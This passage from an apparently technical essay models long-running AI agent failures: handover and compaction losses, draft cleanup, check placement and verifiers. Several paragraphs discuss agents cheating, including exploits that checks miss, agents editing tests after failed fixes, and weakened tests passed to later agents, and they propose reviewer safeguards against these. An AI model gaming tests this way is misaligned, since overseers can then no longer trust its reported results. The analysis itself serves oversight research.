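A handover can ruin a run if, for example, the notes for the next segment leave out something essential. At k = 2, splitting the run in four raises the chance of success if each of the three handovers succeeds more than 84% of the time. At k = 1 or below, splitting never helps. Above k = 1, using more segments lowers the hazard within each one but adds handovers. If the unsplit run has a cumulative hazard of H and each handover adds h, the best number of segments is ((k − 1)H/h)^(1/k), which is about four for the k = 2 row.

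This calculation needs the within-run shape k. Using the curve shape κ instead can make a beneficial split look harmful. An analyst who took a κ of 0.6 from METR's success rates would expect splitting a run into four segments to cut survival to 30%. But a mix of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same κ, and splitting would not change survival on any of those tasks.

Zhao's estimates of k from repeated runs carry a similar risk, because they depend on a short task behaving like the start of a longer one. The two hypothetical agents both complete 30% of two-hour tasks and have a k of 2. Splitting one of these tasks in half raises Agent A's success rate to 55%, because its hazard rises during each run, but leaves Agent B's at 30%, because its hazard is constant within a run.

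A fresh start also has to repair earlier errors, not just clear the context. In the three-state model without repairs, half the runs fail within 44 steps. Three evenly spaced handovers would raise survival over those steps to 76% if each repaired every error made so far, but survival would stay at 50% if they only cleared the context and left the errors in the files.

### What agents lose at a handover

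Many agents already reset themselves through compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a summary when the context fills up. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction loses in *CompAct-Bench*. They used 200 tasks in web search, coding and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped a successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Each of twelve models then summarized the history in about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary.

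On average, only 56.7% of the continued runs succeeded, compared with 68.5% when the best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries. Some of the loss may have come from limiting the agent to as many further actions as the original run had needed, which left little room to repeat work.

The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored. The table gives average success rates after the handover, including one test where the coding agent received the partly changed files but no history or summary.

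| Point of handover | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings are mainly in its context, so a later handover puts more of them at risk, whereas a coding agent's edits remain in the files and it has less left to do late in a run. A quarter of the way through the run, the summary was no better than no history.

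These figures allow a rough test of whether splitting helps. At k = 2, splitting a run in half raises survival from 50% to 71% before any handover losses, so the handover must succeed more than 71% of the time for splitting to help. The agent had reliably solved these tasks before, so its success rate after the handover reasonably estimates how often the handover works. On that basis, a halfway split would roughly break even in coding and clearly hurt in web search, even with a steeply rising hazard. Longer summaries or a looser limit on actions would probably favor splitting.

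Chen and colleagues also compared failed runs with the summaries they started from. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, which was more common in runs that ended early than in those that ran out of actions. Such a summary could lead to an unsupported result in a final report even if the agent writing the report accurately repeated what it had read.

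Repeated compaction can also raise the error rate just after each reset. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operated simulated apps. They restored the apps to their state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue from either the new summary or the context before compaction. With the summary, the agent made about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step, and the rate stayed higher for all five steps they measured. A Weibull curve with k = 2, by contrast, has zero hazard at the start of each segment.

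The harm was greater on longer tasks, where the agent compacted its context more often. Deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarizing at moderate context limits, but much worse at the tightest limit, where it had a 42.2% success rate compared with 72.8% for summarizing. The agent could look up lost information in the apps again, which probably made deletion less harmful than it would be elsewhere.

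Compacting at a better moment may reduce these losses. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to compact its context when it finished a stage of the work, such as finding the cause of a bug. The table shows the model's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Method | Context limit | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 256,000 tokens | 30.4% |
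| Compaction when the context is nearly full | 16,000 tokens | 28.8% |
| Compaction at the end of a stage, trained on corrected examples | 256,000 tokens | 32.2% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 256,000 tokens | 39.6% |

Most of the 9-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving problems and so also trained its coding. Compaction contributed too, since the final model solved fewer problems when Zhang and colleagues ignored its requests to compact. The comparison between the two triggers is less clear because the context limits differed. But the gain of about two points without reinforcement learning came in runs that never reached the limit, which suggests that old material can reduce an agent's performance before it runs out of space.

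### Removing errors without a full reset

Operators can also try to remove only the harmful part of the history. Sinha and colleagues limited how many recent turns Gemma3-12B could see in the running-sum task, and the model kept going for longer as they lowered the limit. That task needs no long memory, but an agent fixing a bug may need to know what it ruled out two hours ago.

A majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly, even when the answers together used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. Prompts to recheck the total were not enough either.

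Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to clean up an incorrect draft before a model used it. In one, the model rewrote the draft. In the other, it planned an approach from scratch, then kept only the steps in the draft that seemed correct and useful. The table compares the results on a mathematics competition (HMMT 2025) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA).

| Model and test | No draft | Incorrect draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
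|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 49.7% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, science | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |

For these models, rewriting worked better than filtering in mathematics but worse in science, so neither was a dependable fix. Cleaning the draft gave better results than having no draft in some cases, but it at least doubled the compute required, and a model could have used the extra compute for a second attempt from scratch.

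Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On AIME 2024, this raised its score with an incorrect draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss the draft had caused. On three other competitions, the training recovered between 6% and 22% of the loss. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts. An agent trained this way might discard sound work that it wrongly judged to be flawed.

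### Where to place checks

The best places for checks depend on what happens after a check finds a problem. If it only stops a run that has already failed, its main benefit is to save wasted work, and operators should check most often when failures are most likely. For three checks in a four-hour run, a simple rule is to have the same cumulative hazard in each interval:

| Within-run shape k | Times of the checks |
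|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 minutes, 1 hour 16 minutes, 2 hours 29 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour, 2 hours, 3 hours |
| 2 | 2 hours, 2 hours 50 minutes, 3 hours 28 minutes |

If a check also repairs the agent's errors, even spacing is best under a rising hazard. Each repair returns the hazard to its starting level, so a long gap between repairs lets the hazard climb too far. In the 44-step example, a single complete repair raises survival from 50% to 63% at step 22, but only to 55% at step 5 or step 39.

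Checks can make splitting useful even under a constant hazard, because the agent can repeat a failed segment without redoing the whole task. Suppose a run with a 50% chance of success has four segments, each with an 84% chance. If a reliable check follows each segment, and the agent can restore the files and retry a failed segment once, 90% of runs succeed. Repeating the entire run once after a failure would give 75%. Both figures assume a second attempt is independent of the first, which is optimistic for agents that tend to solve a given task almost always or almost never.

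Checks triggered by signs of trouble can be more efficient than any fixed schedule. The gaming hazard given earlier was 2% per step when an agent is stuck and 0.02% otherwise. If the agent is stuck on 5% of steps, spread evenly over the run, the average hazard is constant and the step number is no help in deciding when to check. Yet reviewing only the stuck steps would cover 84% of the gaming, compared with 5% for the same number of steps chosen at random.

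Repeated failed tests are an obvious trigger because software can count them. A known error is another. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, fewer than 5% of steps came directly after a wrong step, but those steps contained about 40% of all errors. A known error can serve as a trigger whether it caused the next error or both came from a hard task, because a trigger only needs to predict further errors.

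The first error is hard to recognize. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their own first mistake only about one time in seven. Rahman and colleagues also asked six large models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best identified the exact step in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of its warnings were for runs without a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed software runs.

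Rahman and colleagues got better results with Scout, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters that they trained to label each step of a run as right or wrong. For each task, Scout chose the most promising of several finished runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but the best of the three agents used for comparison reached 76.8% with single attempts.

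Choosing among finished runs can help whatever the shape of the hazard, as long as some attempts succeed and the verifier can recognize them, but it requires several complete runs. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could stop an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, but the gains from Scout do not show how well this would work in the middle of a run.

Allowing more attempts can also lead to more undetected exploits. If each attempt has a 50% chance of honest success and a 5% chance of an exploit that the check misses, allowing one retry after a detected failure raises honest success to 72.5% and undetected exploits to 7.25%. Undetected exploits would increase further if seeing the first failure made the agent more willing to cheat.

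### Keeping evidence for reviewers

Vaid's experiments suggest that removing failures from an agent's context may make the agent less likely to cheat. But a reviewer still needs to see those failures, because a changed test may look like an ordinary correction unless the reviewer can see that the agent edited it after three fixes had failed.

Cleaning the history can also hide a problem from the next agent, as it did when Pakhomov and colleagues corrected a wrong entry in the history but not in the grid. Similarly, a fresh agent that receives weakened tests and a tidy summary may treat the tests as genuine and build on work that never passed the original tests.

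Operators can give the agent a short context and still keep the complete log and the original tests where it cannot change them. Comparing the current tests with the originals at every handover would reveal any edits, even if the summary does not mention them. Saving only the steps that looked wrong would not be enough. Of the 65 unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit, 54% came at steps that the annotators had labelled correct, and a keyword search would have missed 77%.
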